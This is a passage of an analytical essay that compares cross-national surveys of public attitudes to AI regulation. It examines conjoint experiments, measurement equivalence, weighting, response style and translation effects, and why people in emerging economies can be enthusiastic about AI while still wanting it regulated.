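Respondents in five countries preferred international rules. Americans were indifferent, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, especially for warfare, though both publics might still accept some international agreements. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv report a separate conjoint experiment, run in 2024 with 45,135 people in the US, the UK, Germany, Japan, India and China. All of its proposals were international agreements, which varied in how many countries took part, who led the drafting, how the agreement would be enforced and what it covered. People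 preferred agreements with many members and some form of enforcement, and in all six countries they preferred the United Nations to lead. Respondents couldn't choose national rules instead, so the experiment doesn't show whether they want an international agreement at all.

### What "safety" meant

None of the three domains covered frontier AI. The introductions described call centres, facial recognition and attack drones, not a general-purpose system that might help someone make a biological weapon or might escape its developer's control. A general preference for safety may well extend to those dangers, but the experiment didn't test that.

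"Safety" may have meant different things in different domains. The introduction to the workplace domain gave the loss of many jobs as the main worry, so respondents probably counted job security as part of "people's safety against AI harms" there. In warfare, they could have taken it to mean avoiding civilian deaths. People's choices also don't always follow their biggest worries. Gallego and colleagues found that respondents worried most about autonomous weapons and job losses but most often chose proposals about protecting user data.

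Testing wasn't among the features, so someone who chose safety might have wanted independent tests before release, a ban on facial recognition or compensation for workers who lose their jobs. The choice between governments and firms doesn't show who people want to check AI systems, because it covered only who develops the rules, and independent experts weren't an option. The results are consistent with the support for testing in other polls, but they aren't further evidence of it.

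Another worry is that "safety" sounds better than "innovation". The safety label referred to people and harms, while the innovation label didn't specify who would benefit. Lundgren and Tallberg anticipated this objection. They gave the benefits of AI about as much space and detail as the dangers in each introduction, and worded the labels in parallel. This should have helped, but respondents could easily have forgotten about economic growth by the time they reached a table that included "people's safety".

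Researchers often say that conjoint experiments reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that looks good, and *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023) repeats the claim. In theory, a respondent can choose a less respectable option and credit one of its other features. But the proposals here had only two other features, so respondents had few other ways to explain their choice. In about one pair in seven (counted as before), the proposals differed only in their aim, so the respondent was choosing only between safety and innovation.

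The 61% probably overstates how many people would choose safety if the proposals spelled out what they'd lose, though it's hard to say by how much. The label can't explain the whole result, since translations of the same words barely affected people's choices in India and China. There is also some evidence that people in rich democracies still prefer safety when a downside is stated. Digi24 reports that in the September 2026 Politico poll, majorities in several countries said it would be acceptable for their country to fall behind on AI if that meant a safer and more responsible approach.

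### Is policy out of line with the public?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that there is a "systematic misalignment" between the dominant approaches to regulation and what citizens want. They reached this conclusion by predicting how often people would choose each of the eight possible proposals and matching proposals to real policies. The most popular proposal combined safety, government and international rules, which they liken to the EU's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The least popular combined innovation, technology firms and national rules, which they liken to the current American approach. I calculate from their estimates that people would choose the first about 59% of the time and the second about 41%.

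The researchers' preregistration covers their main results but not this matching, which they acknowledge was exploratory. The matching also depends on debatable labels. They say the G7's Hiroshima AI Process falls short of public preferences because it relies on voluntary self-regulation, but they group the OECD principles, which are a recommendation and not a law, with the most popular model. Respondents never chose between binding and voluntary rules, so the experiment can't show which they prefer.

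The claim also fits some countries much better than others. It is most convincing for the United States, where people preferred safety by a wide margin and government by a small one, while federal policy has emphasised innovation and self-regulation. Even there, the public was indifferent to international rules, so policy and opinion don't conflict on that point. States also make policy. Social Europe reports that California's governor, who vetoed a frontier AI safety bill in 2024, has since told state authorities to develop new safety proposals, possibly including a "kill switch" for frontier models.

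In Europe, the AI Act is close to what Germans chose, so any gap between policy and public opinion would have to come from the EU's more recent moves. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) argues that these moves put industry first, noting that a European Commission plan for AI mentions innovation 62 times in 25 pages. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, had surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the US. When asked to pick the three things AI regulation should protect, respondents put human rights first in every country, and economic well-being also came ahead of innovation. This supports Lundgren and Tallberg on the aim of regulation, although the survey's wording was quite different. But respondents wanted only high-risk AI regulated, and many were ambivalent about how to do it. The EU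 has since postponed some of its rules for high-risk systems, which seems to go against what they wanted.

In China there is little sign of misalignment between public preferences and government policy. Chinese respondents wanted the government to set national rules, which is broadly what it does, and were nearly indifferent about whether those rules should favour safety or innovation.

Lundgren and Tallberg also warn that governments which ignore these preferences risk losing public support. The ratings suggest some caution about that. On the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, their estimates imply an average rating of about 4.8 for the most popular combination and 4.5 for the least popular. People who rate both approaches slightly above neutral may have a preference without caring enough to vote on it. (Ratings are a less reliable guide than choices, because people in different countries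 use the scale differently.)

Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with those who had none of the three. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government was 8.6 points stronger. If officials share the outlook of other well-off professionals, they may care less about safety than the public does, which might help explain why policy and public opinion diverge. But part of the gap could come from the mix of countries. High earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, against about 13% in Germany, Britain and the US, so the first group probably contained more people from India and China, where the overall preference for safety was weakest.

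## How far the surveys can be compared

In October 2023, 76% of British respondents and 59% of Japanese respondents agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI. This gap shows that Britons want testing more only if the English and Japanese questions meant the same thing, and if a British and a Japanese person with the same opinion would have chosen the same answer. Survey researchers say a question has measurement equivalence (or measurement invariance) when it measures the same thing on the same scale in each country.

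### Same concept, same units, same zero point

Measurement equivalence has three usual levels, which can be illustrated with thermometers. If one of two instruments measures humidity instead of temperature, their readings cannot be compared. If one shows Celsius and the other Fahrenheit, both measure temperature, but a rise of ten degrees on one is not a rise of ten on the other. Celsius and kelvin have units of the same size, so rises are comparable, but their zero points differ, so 280 kelvin is colder than 20 degrees Celsius.

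| Level | What must be the same in each country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The concept: the same questions belong together | Whether people organise the topic in the same way |
| Metric | Also the size of the units | How strongly one attitude goes with another |
| Scalar | Also the zero point | Average levels of support |

The usual test is multi-group factor analysis. It treats several questions as signs of one underlying attitude and models a person's answer to each question as

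answer = τ + λ × attitude + error

The loading, λ, is the number of points by which the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit, and the intercept, τ, is the expected answer when the attitude is zero. Metric equivalence requires each question's λ to be equal across countries, and scalar equivalence requires equal τ as well. Suppose λ is 0.8 everywhere and people in two countries have the same average attitude, 5. If τ is 1.0 in the first country and 1.5 in the second, the average answers are 5.0 and 5.5. A newspaper would report stronger support in the second country, even though the average attitudes are the same.

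Researchers fit the model first with no restrictions, then with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts, and check how much the fit worsens at each step. *Why are some countries rich and others poor?*, a study of how people in different countries explain inequality, gives common cut-offs for two measures of fit: at each step, the CFI should fall by less than 0.01 and the RMSEA should rise by less than 0.015. The study's own scale passed the first two levels and failed the third, so relationships between variables could be compared across countries, but averages had to be compared with caution.

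*Generative AI-related employment threat, AI optimism, and employment anxiety*, which compared domestic and international students at a Chinese university, shows how a single question can make a test of comparability fail. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI only from 0.956 to 0.954, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it to 0.943, a drop just over the limit. The problem was an item about not finding a satisfactory job after graduation, which the two groups answered differently even when they were equally anxious overall. When the researchers let that item's intercept differ between the groups, the CFI rose to 0.953. They call the result a "limited basis for group comparisons", even though all the students attended the same university.

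The method needs several questions about the same attitude, because a single question gives no pattern of answers to compare. Most polling on AI oversight relies on single questions, such as "AI requires regulation" and Deltapoll's item on independent experts. The method cannot be used on these questions, however good the survey is.

### One partial pass

At least one cross-national survey about AI has partly passed the test for average levels. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The answers met the first two levels. They met the third, the test for average levels, only when the researchers treated attitudes to lethal and non-lethal uses as separate rather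 than as one attitude.

Researchers can compare average support for lethal uses of AI in China and Germany, but not average support for military AI as a whole. Even the comparison of lethal uses depends on treating support as two attitudes rather than one, and the two-attitude model fitted the answers only marginally better. Support for military AI is also a different subject from support for AI testing or regulation.

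Other work on AI attitudes gives less reassurance about comparing countries. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, translated a 12-item scale into Chinese and tested it on 920 undergraduates. They checked equivalence between men and women and between academic disciplines, but not between China and other countries. *Conditional Values* (2026) compares attitudes to AI in 24 country samples. Rerunning its analysis on only the questions with enough answers in every country hardly changed the results, but the paper acknowledges that its checks "do not establish language invariance".

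The zero point can also move with the kind of AI. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) asked about threats from AI in three areas of use. The loadings were similar enough across the areas, but the intercepts were not, and the questions on loan decisions seemed to be the main problem. This matters when comparing surveys because respondents in different surveys may have been thinking about different kinds of AI, such as loan systems or chatbots.

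### Who answered, and how much each answer counts

Even equivalent questions give misleading comparisons if the samples differ. Pew's face-to-face interviews in India could include people without internet access, but the online panel Lundgren and Tallberg used could not. Before weighting, 58% of their Indian respondents had or expected to get a higher-education degree, and only 5%, about 107 people, had no more than lower secondary schooling.

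Timing also differs within *Conditional Values*, which began fieldwork in 2024 in 16 countries and in 2025 in the other eight. When the analysis covered only the first 16, about 13% of the estimated relationships changed sign, perhaps because opinion had shifted or because the two groups contain different countries.

Weighting can restore the right mix of education levels, but at a price. If one person in a sample of 100 counted as much as the other 99 together, half the result would depend on that one person's mood. The effective sample size measures this loss. It's the size of an equal-weight random sample that would be as precise as the weighted sample at hand, and the usual approximation is

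effective sample size = n / (1 + CV²)

where n is the number of people interviewed and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. (The bottom of the fraction is the part of the design effect that comes from weighting.) For India, n is 2,060 and the CV is 2.39, so the effective sample size is 2,060 / 6.71, or about 307. The margin of error at 50% then grows from 2.2 points to 5.6. For China, n is 2,036 and the CV is only 0.24, which gives 2,036 / 1.06, or about 1,925, and the margin stays at 2.2 points. Two samples of almost the same size on paper therefore differ in precision by a factor of two and a half.

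The table gives the same calculation for all seven countries, using the weights that Lundgren and Tallberg published.

| Country | Interviewed | Lower secondary schooling or less, unweighted | CV of weights | Effective sample size | Margin of error at 50% | Passed attention check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2,066 | 10% | 0.87 | 1,176 | ±2.9 | 59% |
| China | 2,036 | 15% | 0.24 | 1,925 | ±2.2 | 69% |
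| Germany | 2,010 | 12% | 0.16 | 1,960 | ±2.2 | 60% |
| India | 2,060 | 5% | 2.39 | 307 | ±5.6 | 47% |
| South Africa | 2,026 | 4% | 2.37 | 306 | ±5.6 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | 2,029 | 3% | 1.89 | 444 | ±4.7 | 62% |
| United States | 2,012 | 7% | 0.23 | 1,911 | ±2.2 | 57% |

Small effective sample sizes aren't confined to poorer countries. Britain's in this table is, surprisingly, only about a quarter of Germany's, because so few people with little schooling took part and some respondents were counted 16 times.

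The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to people's opinions, so its results are approximate. But in the published experiment, the margin of error on the preference for safety over innovation was more than twice as large for India as for China, close to the ratio of 2.5 that the formula predicts.

The heavy weights in India raise a further problem. Judging by the spread of the weights, the 107 or so respondents with little schooling could account for more than half of the weighted result. They had joined an online survey panel, which most Indians with little schooling presumably haven't, so they are probably not typical of the group they represent, and weighting doesn't correct for that.

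The AI Policy Institute's margin of error of ±4.2 points for 1,007 people implies an effective sample of about 540.

### Agreeing with everything

Response style, a person's habit of answering scales in a certain way whatever the question, could explain one of the odder results in the seven-country survey. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation (5.59 out of 7, against 4.77 in India), yet split almost evenly between safety and innovation when they had to choose. They also rated every proposal in the experiment higher than people elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg think the high ratings likely reflect response style rather than real enthusiasm, and for that reason they treat the forced choice as the better measure. A person can agree with every statement in a survey, but can't pick both proposals. (Some people in China may also hesitate to give answers that seem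 politically unwelcome, which is a separate problem.)

The order of countries can depend on how the researcher summarizes the answers, because answers vary more in some countries than in others. The standard deviation on the regulation item was 1.00 in China and 1.97 in India, so Chinese answers were close together while Indian answers ran across the whole scale. Holding age, education, income and several attitudes constant, Lundgren and Tallberg found that China's average score was 0.3 points below Britain's. When they made the same comparison but counted everyone who answered 5 or more as a supporter, China came out ahead, though this difference could be due to chance. Probably more Chinese respondents agreed mildly, while more Britons either agreed strongly or didn't agree at all.

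The easiest way to check for response style is to ask whether people agree with opposing statements, as Jungherr and colleagues did on military force. Respondents in Taiwan tended to agree that it should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (an average of 5.31 out of 7), but also that military force is never justified (5.48). In Britain the averages were 5.35 and 3.66, which are more consistent with each other. Taiwanese respondents may agree more readily with whatever they read, or the second statement may be milder in translation. Either way, comparing Taiwan's average with Britain's on just one of these statements would be misleading.

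Lundgren and Tallberg's regulation item had no opposite version. If they had also asked whether AI can do without regulation, we would know how much of the 5.59 score in China came from a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

### Attention

Lundgren and Tallberg hid an instruction inside a question about news sources, telling respondents to ignore the question and tick only "radio" and "TikTok". About 61% did so, ranging from 47% in India to 72% in South Africa. The check was demanding, since anyone who skimmed the question and honestly ticked "television" failed.

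Random clicking could have pulled the results towards 50%. In the extreme case, where everyone who failed the attention check chose at random, India's preference for safety among attentive people would be 6.4 points, compared with 3.0 in the published results. China's would rise from 1.3 to 1.9 and Britain's from 22.2 to 36, but the order of the seven countries would stay the same. Lundgren and Tallberg also repeated the analysis with only the 8,631 people who passed the check. Their conclusions held, and the preferences were slightly stronger.

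If the 31% of Chinese respondents who failed the check had answered at random on the seven-point regulation scale, the standard deviation would have been at least 1.4. It was 1.0, so some of them must not have answered at random. The extreme case, in which everyone who failed did so, therefore overstates the damage, at least for China.

Pollsters also treat inattentive respondents differently, so two pollsters could interview the same people with the same questions and report different figures. Lundgren and Tallberg kept inattentive respondents in the main analysis, while the AI Policy Institute gave them less weight. For Jungherr and colleagues' survey, the polling company removed 1,388 people for answering too fast or giving the same answer down the page, and another 241 for failing two of three attention checks. Together they made up about 15% of the people who would otherwise have been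 in the sample.

### Wording and translation

In the AI Policy Institute's survey of June 2026, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. This range gives an idea of how much wording can matter among people who share a country and a language.

| Question | For oversight | Alternative or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
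| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

The 19-point range is wider than the 17-point gap between Japan and Britain on independent testing. Wording explains only part of the range, because the questions also describe different policies. Someone can want safety standards and still distrust testing by national-security agencies.

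The survey's questions on data centres are a clearer example. Voters chose between banning local data centres and allowing them, and the ban was worded identically each time. 57% chose the ban when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety guardrails. Changing the alternative therefore lowered support for the same ban by 19 points. If pollsters in two countries offer different alternatives, a gap of that size between their results is not evidence that the two publics differ.

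Translation introduces unintended differences in wording. Jungherr and colleagues wrote their questionnaire in German. Translators at the polling company Ipsos put it into English, then translated the English version into the other languages. Other linguists then reviewed the translations. Despite this review, the published questions don't match. The German version says that uncontrolled AI development *will* be an existential threat to humanity, while the English, French and Italian versions say that it *could* be. The German statement on jobs says that AI will destroy many of them, while the English one calls widespread job losses "likely".

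Average agreement with the existential-threat statement was 5.03 in Germany, 5.60 in Britain and 5.65 in France. The German version said the threat will happen, while the British and French versions said it could. The stronger claim is harder to agree with, so Germans may be just as worried as the British and French. But Italians also read the "could" version and averaged only 4.85, so wording can't account for every difference.

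The word "regulation" may well cause the same problem. In English it can mean laws, detailed rules from an agency, or a code that an industry writes for itself, and Lundgren and Tallberg's questionnaire includes the phrase "private self-regulation by technology firms". A Chinese translator might choose *jianguan*, which suggests supervision by an authority, or *guifan*, which is closer to setting norms. Respondents could easily agree more with one than the other. Lundgren and Tallberg used professional translators, but their supplement reproduces the questionnaire only in English, so readers can't check which word Chinese respondents saw.

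### Opinions about an unfamiliar subject

Many respondents to cross-national polls on AI have hardly thought about the subject. Lundgren and Tallberg included three easy knowledge questions, such as which of four companies is known for developing AI, and only 23% of respondents got all three right. People without a settled view still have to choose an answer if the survey doesn't let them skip the question or say they don't know. Their answers depend more on wording, question order and response style than those of people with settled views.

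Jungherr and colleagues' survey let people leave questions unanswered. In Britain, 934 of 1,000 respondents gave a view on whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control, but only 767 rated a specific weapon that does so. Rating the weapon requires some idea of what such a system is like, which people don't need in order to have a view on the moral principle.

The share of people with an opinion also differs between countries. In Taiwan, 857 of 1,000 people rated all six military uses of AI, compared with 827 in China and 567 in France. A French average therefore describes the people who felt able to answer, and the researchers had to estimate the missing answers for their main analysis. If another pollster had required everyone to answer, France would have gained far more reluctant answers than Taiwan, and the gap could have changed even if opinions had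 not.

Respondents' knowledge of AI can affect what a question measures. *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale* tested a scale of people's confidence in dealing with AI on 700 people with low knowledge of AI and 176 with high knowledge. In the low-knowledge group, some questions had negative loadings, meaning that more confident people tended to score lower on them. The scale still passed the test for equal units by the standard cut-offs, with a CFI drop of 0.009. Knowledge of AI may also vary between countries, so a difference between two countries' results can be partly due to how much their respondents know.

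### Which comparisons hold up

Comparisons between two answers from the same people are the safest, because a country's response style affects both answers and largely cancels out. Deltapoll's Japanese respondents were 8 points more likely to support testing by independent experts than by a government-backed institute, and in Britain the difference was 14 points. If Japanese people are less likely to agree with statements in general, that would lower both Japanese figures without changing their order. So it's fairly safe to conclude that both publics preferred independent experts, but it's uncertain whether Britons want testing more than Japanese people do.

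The direction of opinion within a country is also fairly reliable when people had to choose between options and the result wasn't close. In the seven-country experiment, about 69% of Britons picked safety when the two proposals had different aims, and the problems above are unlikely to turn that into a minority. In India the split was about 53% to 47%, so even the direction is doubtful. A majority agreeing with a statement is weaker evidence, since some people may have agreed out of habit.

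Comparing the size of such preferences between countries requires further assumptions, but not that the response scale has the same zero point in each country. The 21-point difference between the British and Chinese preferences for safety is too large to be explained by sampling error, response style or random clicking, though translation or unusual samples could still account for part of it. The published margins of error are too wide to establish smaller differences, such as those between Britain and Germany, the United States and South Africa, or India and China.

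Rankings of countries by how many people agree, or how strongly, are the least reliable comparisons. China's lead over Britain on the regulation item is 0.05 points, with a margin of error of about 0.14. India's score is 0.82 points below China's, which is far more than chance would produce, but response style could account for much of the gap. Such rankings require scalar equivalence, which Jungherr and colleagues could show only for military AI, and only after splitting it in two.

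## Enthusiasm for AI and support for regulation in emerging economies

People in many emerging economies are more enthusiastic about AI than people in rich countries. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) describes a Public First survey of 15 countries in which Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic. Yet most people in nearly every emerging economy surveyed say that AI needs regulation.

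This is only a puzzle if wanting rules for a technology means disliking it. Frequent flyers are usually glad that someone inspects the planes.

### How optimists can want rules

Take an invented country of 100 people:

| | Wants AI regulated | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about AI | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Not optimistic | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

In this example, 42 of the 70 optimists and 18 of the 30 other people want regulation, which is 60% of each group. If only 40 of the 100 people were optimistic and the two attitudes were still unrelated, 24 optimists and 36 others would want regulation, again 60 people in total. A pollster therefore couldn't use a country's level of optimism to predict its demand for regulation.

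Many Nigerians who are optimistic about AI also want it regulated. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 74% of Nigerians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, and at least 57% agreed that AI needs regulation. Even if all of the 26% who didn't think the benefits outweighed the risks wanted regulation, at least 31% of Nigerians must have been optimists who wanted it too. These optimists made up more than half of those who supported regulation.

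### Forty-seven countries

For that study, Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people around the end of 2024, just over 1,000 in each country. Across the 47 countries, 70% agreed that regulation of AI is needed, 17% thought it wasn't, and 13% were unsure. Support ranged from 48% in India, the only country without a majority, to 86% in Finland. The second-lowest figure was 57%, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

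Only 43% thought the current rules were adequate. This figure combines answers to four questions: whether AI has adequate regulation, whether current law helps make its use safe, whether governance processes protect against problems, and whether the safeguards are enough to make the respondent comfortable. Few can have had particular laws in mind, because 83% weren't aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country.

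The researchers used the International Monetary Fund's classification, which puts 17 of the countries in the emerging group and 30 in the advanced group.

| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| Accept the use of AI at least moderately | 84% | 65% |
| Expect benefits from AI | 90% | 79% |
| Have experienced or seen benefits | 82% | 65% |
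| Think benefits outweigh risks | About 50% | 38% |
| Concerned about risks | 78% | 79% |
| Think current rules are adequate | 55% | 37% |
| Think there is already too much regulation | 38% | 20% |
| Think regulation is needed (calculated) | 63% or more | 74% or less |

The last row is a calculation from the study's country figures, which limit how far apart the two groups can be. The gap would be largest if the 17 emerging economies had the 17 lowest figures. Their average would then be 63% and the advanced economies' average 74%, a gap of about 11 points, compared with 18 points on trust. So people in emerging economies may well want regulation somewhat less, but most still want it.

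People in emerging and advanced economies are equally concerned about the risks of AI, but those in emerging economies are more likely to expect benefits and to have seen them already. This largely explains why they can be enthusiastic about AI and still support regulation, since someone who expects a lot from AI but worries about fraud, privacy and job losses has reasons both to welcome it and to want rules.

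"Emerging economies" is a loose category, and willingness to trust AI within it ranged from 41% in Poland to 79% in Nigeria. Gillespie and colleagues single out six countries as consistently enthusiastic: India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Between 67% and 73% of people in those six thought current rules were adequate, which implies an average of about 47% for the other 11 emerging economies. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are far richer than Nigeria or India, so the six don't all have low incomes.

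Respondents rated whether various safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. These questions are fairly close to the topic of testing AI before release, which the study didn't cover. Monitoring a system's accuracy and reliability would increase willingness to trust for 84% of respondents, and assurance by an independent third party would do so for 74%. Averaged over all the safeguards, agreement was lowest in Japan (69%) and highest in Türkiye and Nigeria (89% each). Nigerians were among the keenest on AI and also among the most likely to say that checks would increase their trust, though this doesn't show that they want the checks to be compulsory.

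### Excited, nervous or barely aware

Each year, Ipsos asks in separate questions whether products and services that use AI make people excited and whether they make people nervous. In the 2026 AI Monitor, the averages across 32 countries were 51% excited and 50% nervous, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* notes that many people said both, and describes people in Asia and Latin America as more excited on average and more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks.

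In Britain, 29% were excited and 62% nervous. Verlag Strohmayer's *Ipsos KI-Monitor* reports 37% and 41% for Germany, both below average. Only 38% of Britons and 37% of Germans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 70% in Malaysia (Malay Mail, 2026).

Enthusiasm looks much weaker when people have to weigh it against concern. For Pew's 2025 study, Poushter and colleagues asked whether people were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, more concerned than excited, or equally both. No more than three in ten people were mainly excited in any of the 25 countries, which included India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, a similar share to that in the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece. Gillespie and colleagues also found concern in Brazil, where 75% of people were worried and only 44%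 saw more benefits than risks, but Public First's survey puts the country among the most optimistic.

Poushter and colleagues also found that only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Awareness was higher in countries with higher income per person. Reported enthusiasm for AI among Indians may therefore come from people with only a vague idea of what AI is, or from a small group who know it well, depending on how the pollster recruited respondents.

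Two surveys published within a week of each other in September 2026, each covering 37 countries, show how much people's answers about AI depend on the subject of the question. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern, though worry is high in Western countries. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Both can be right, because people can expect AI to be good for them or for medicine but bad for employment.

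### Do people expect to get richer?

Zhang and Johnson say that optimism about AI in developing countries is often linked to hopes that it will bring growth and opportunity. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may be more useful where it fills gaps, for example by improving diagnosis in places with few doctors. In their statistical model, expected benefits predicted trust in AI much more strongly than perceived risks did (coefficients of 0.23 and −0.08).

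The evidence is better for personal benefits than for national ones. In Malaysia, 82% of people told Ipsos that AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year, but Malaysians were less sure that AI would help the job market or the national economy. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, 46% of people in emerging economies had experienced or seen job losses due to AI, compared with 34% in advanced economies. Job loss was the top or joint top concern in China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, while almost everywhere else people worried most about cybersecurity or losing human contact.

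Expectations about AI and jobs don't divide emerging economies from advanced ones very neatly. In Ipsos data from Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, more than 60% of people in India, Nigeria, Mexico and the UAE expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, but so did more than 60% in Japan and South Korea, which are rich.

People may welcome AI because they expect to gain from it. This explains why the same people want it regulated only to the extent that those who expect AI to reshape their working lives have more reason to care how that happens.

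### Do they use it more?

Another possibility is that people in emerging economies like AI because they use it. In the Melbourne study, 80% of them used AI tools at least every few months, compared with 58% in advanced economies, and people who used AI more also tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.48). In Verlag Strohmayer's report on the 2026 Ipsos survey, at least 80% of workers in China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand said AI had saved them time, compared with 38% in Germany, the lowest figure among the 32 countries.

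This evidence has two weaknesses. First, people who already like AI are more likely to try it, so the correlation would appear even if using AI changed nobody's mind. Second, heavy use may be typical of the survey respondents but not of their countries' populations. Stanford HAI contrasts the survey figures for workplace use with population-wide data, in which AI adoption rises with income per person. If richer countries do use AI more, greater use can't explain why poorer ones are keener on it.

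### Are existing protections too weak?

People in emerging economies were much more likely than people in advanced economies to call the current rules adequate, and majorities in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE thought there was already too much AI regulation. Support for AI rules in emerging economies therefore doesn't seem to come from a sense that other laws fail to protect people, though Gillespie and colleagues point out that consumer and privacy laws are weak in some places.

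Few people were aware of any AI rules, so many were probably wrong about how well the law protected them. But a lack of protection they hadn't noticed can't be why they asked for more.

Perceived protection explains enthusiasm better. People who thought the rules adequate were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67), and in the model of trust, the combination of adequate safeguards and confidence in the organisations that build and use AI had the largest coefficient, 0.62. Someone who believes the government has AI under control has less reason to worry about it. But a general habit of giving favourable answers would produce the same correlation, and because the survey measured everything at one point in time, it can't show whether confidence in the rules comes before or after trust in AI.

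This may also help explain why support for regulation was lowest in India and the UAE. "Regulation is needed" could mean that AI should have rules, or that it should have *more* rules than it has now. Someone satisfied with the present rules would agree with the first and might reject the second.

### Whom did the pollsters reach?

Online panels miss far more people in India than in Germany. In the Melbourne study, 87% of the Indian sample and 78% of the Nigerian sample had a university degree, and 92% in both countries reported using AI regularly or occasionally. A few months later, Pew interviewed people in their homes in India and found that 14% had heard a lot about AI. The two surveys reached different parts of the Indian population. Someone can use a chatbot without having heard much about AI, but this can hardly account for such a large difference.

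An online sample of urban graduates will tend to exaggerate enthusiasm for AI in a poor country, because the people it leaves out are probably less keen. Poushter and colleagues found that people with less education were generally more concerned about AI and less aware of it, while those who were online almost constantly were more likely to be mainly excited.

Gillespie and colleagues checked whether age and education explained the differences between countries by holding both constant, and the differences remained. Indian graduates on the panel were therefore keener on AI than, for example, comparable German graduates. But we can't infer anything from this about Indians who have neither a degree nor an internet connection, because hardly any of them took part.

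It's less clear how including the people missing from the samples would change the figures on regulation. Many would have no view and, if pressed by an interviewer, might answer either way. Of the five explanations, this one is the best-supported reason to doubt the size of the enthusiasm gap, but it's of little use for judging demand for regulation.

### Do they just agree more?

A tendency to agree with survey statements could in principle be enough on its own to explain why respondents in emerging economies report both enthusiasm for AI and support for regulating it. It could also inflate Ipsos' figures for both excitement and nervousness.

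In the Melbourne study, respondents in India readily agreed that AI was trustworthy and the rules adequate, but India had the lowest agreement of all 47 countries that regulation is needed. This is evidence against the idea that respondents were agreeing with survey statements indiscriminately, since that would have raised the last figure too.

The other evidence comes from the questions on benefits and risks, which used the same answer scale, from "not at all" to "to a very large extent". A habit of choosing high answers should raise both expected benefits and concern about risks. Yet people in emerging economies were 11 points more likely to expect benefits and no more likely to be concerned about risks. The habit might be hiding a lower level of concern, so the equality on risks is less certain than the difference between the two results. When respondents had to weigh benefits against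 risks in a single question, people in emerging economies were again more positive, by about 12 points.

The people surveyed in emerging economies are probably more enthusiastic about AI, though a tendency to agree with survey statements may well exaggerate the difference. The evidence that they support regulation is weaker, since an unknown number of the 70% who agreed may have done so out of habit.

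### India and South Africa

Other evidence weakens the claim that publics enthusiastic about AI want it regulated as much as wary ones do. In Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey, respondents in India and South Africa agreed least, on average, of those in seven countries that AI requires regulation. Even India's average leaned toward agreement, though by less than a point.

For India, this matches the Melbourne study's result. The two results aren't fully independent, however, because both teams recruited through the panel company Dynata and ended up with Indian samples containing a high proportion of graduates. The match may therefore reflect who is on Dynata's Indian panel rather than opinion in India more broadly.

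A forced-choice question gave the opposite ranking. Google and Ipsos asked people in 21 countries whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, or to use regulation to protect industries that AI might affect. Stanford HAI reports that 58% overall chose innovation. Only India (54%), South Africa (53%) and Ireland (52%) leaned towards regulation. In Nigeria, 71% chose innovation, the highest share, and in Brazil 62% did.

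India ranks last in support for regulation when people rate whether AI needs it, but first when they choose between regulation and innovation. This may be partly because the Google question describes regulation as protection for industries, so a person who fears for local jobs could choose it while seeing little need for AI rules in general. The question also sets regulation against medical progress, which is a much more attractive alternative than letting AI developers do as they like. Google sells AI products and has an interest in the results, though that wouldn't explain why India and South Africa differ from the other countries.

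South Africans showed weak agreement with "regulation", but in Lundgren and Tallberg's choice experiment they preferred safety to innovation almost as strongly as Americans did. Weak agreement with "regulation" therefore does not necessarily mean indifference to safety.

### Rich countries differ too

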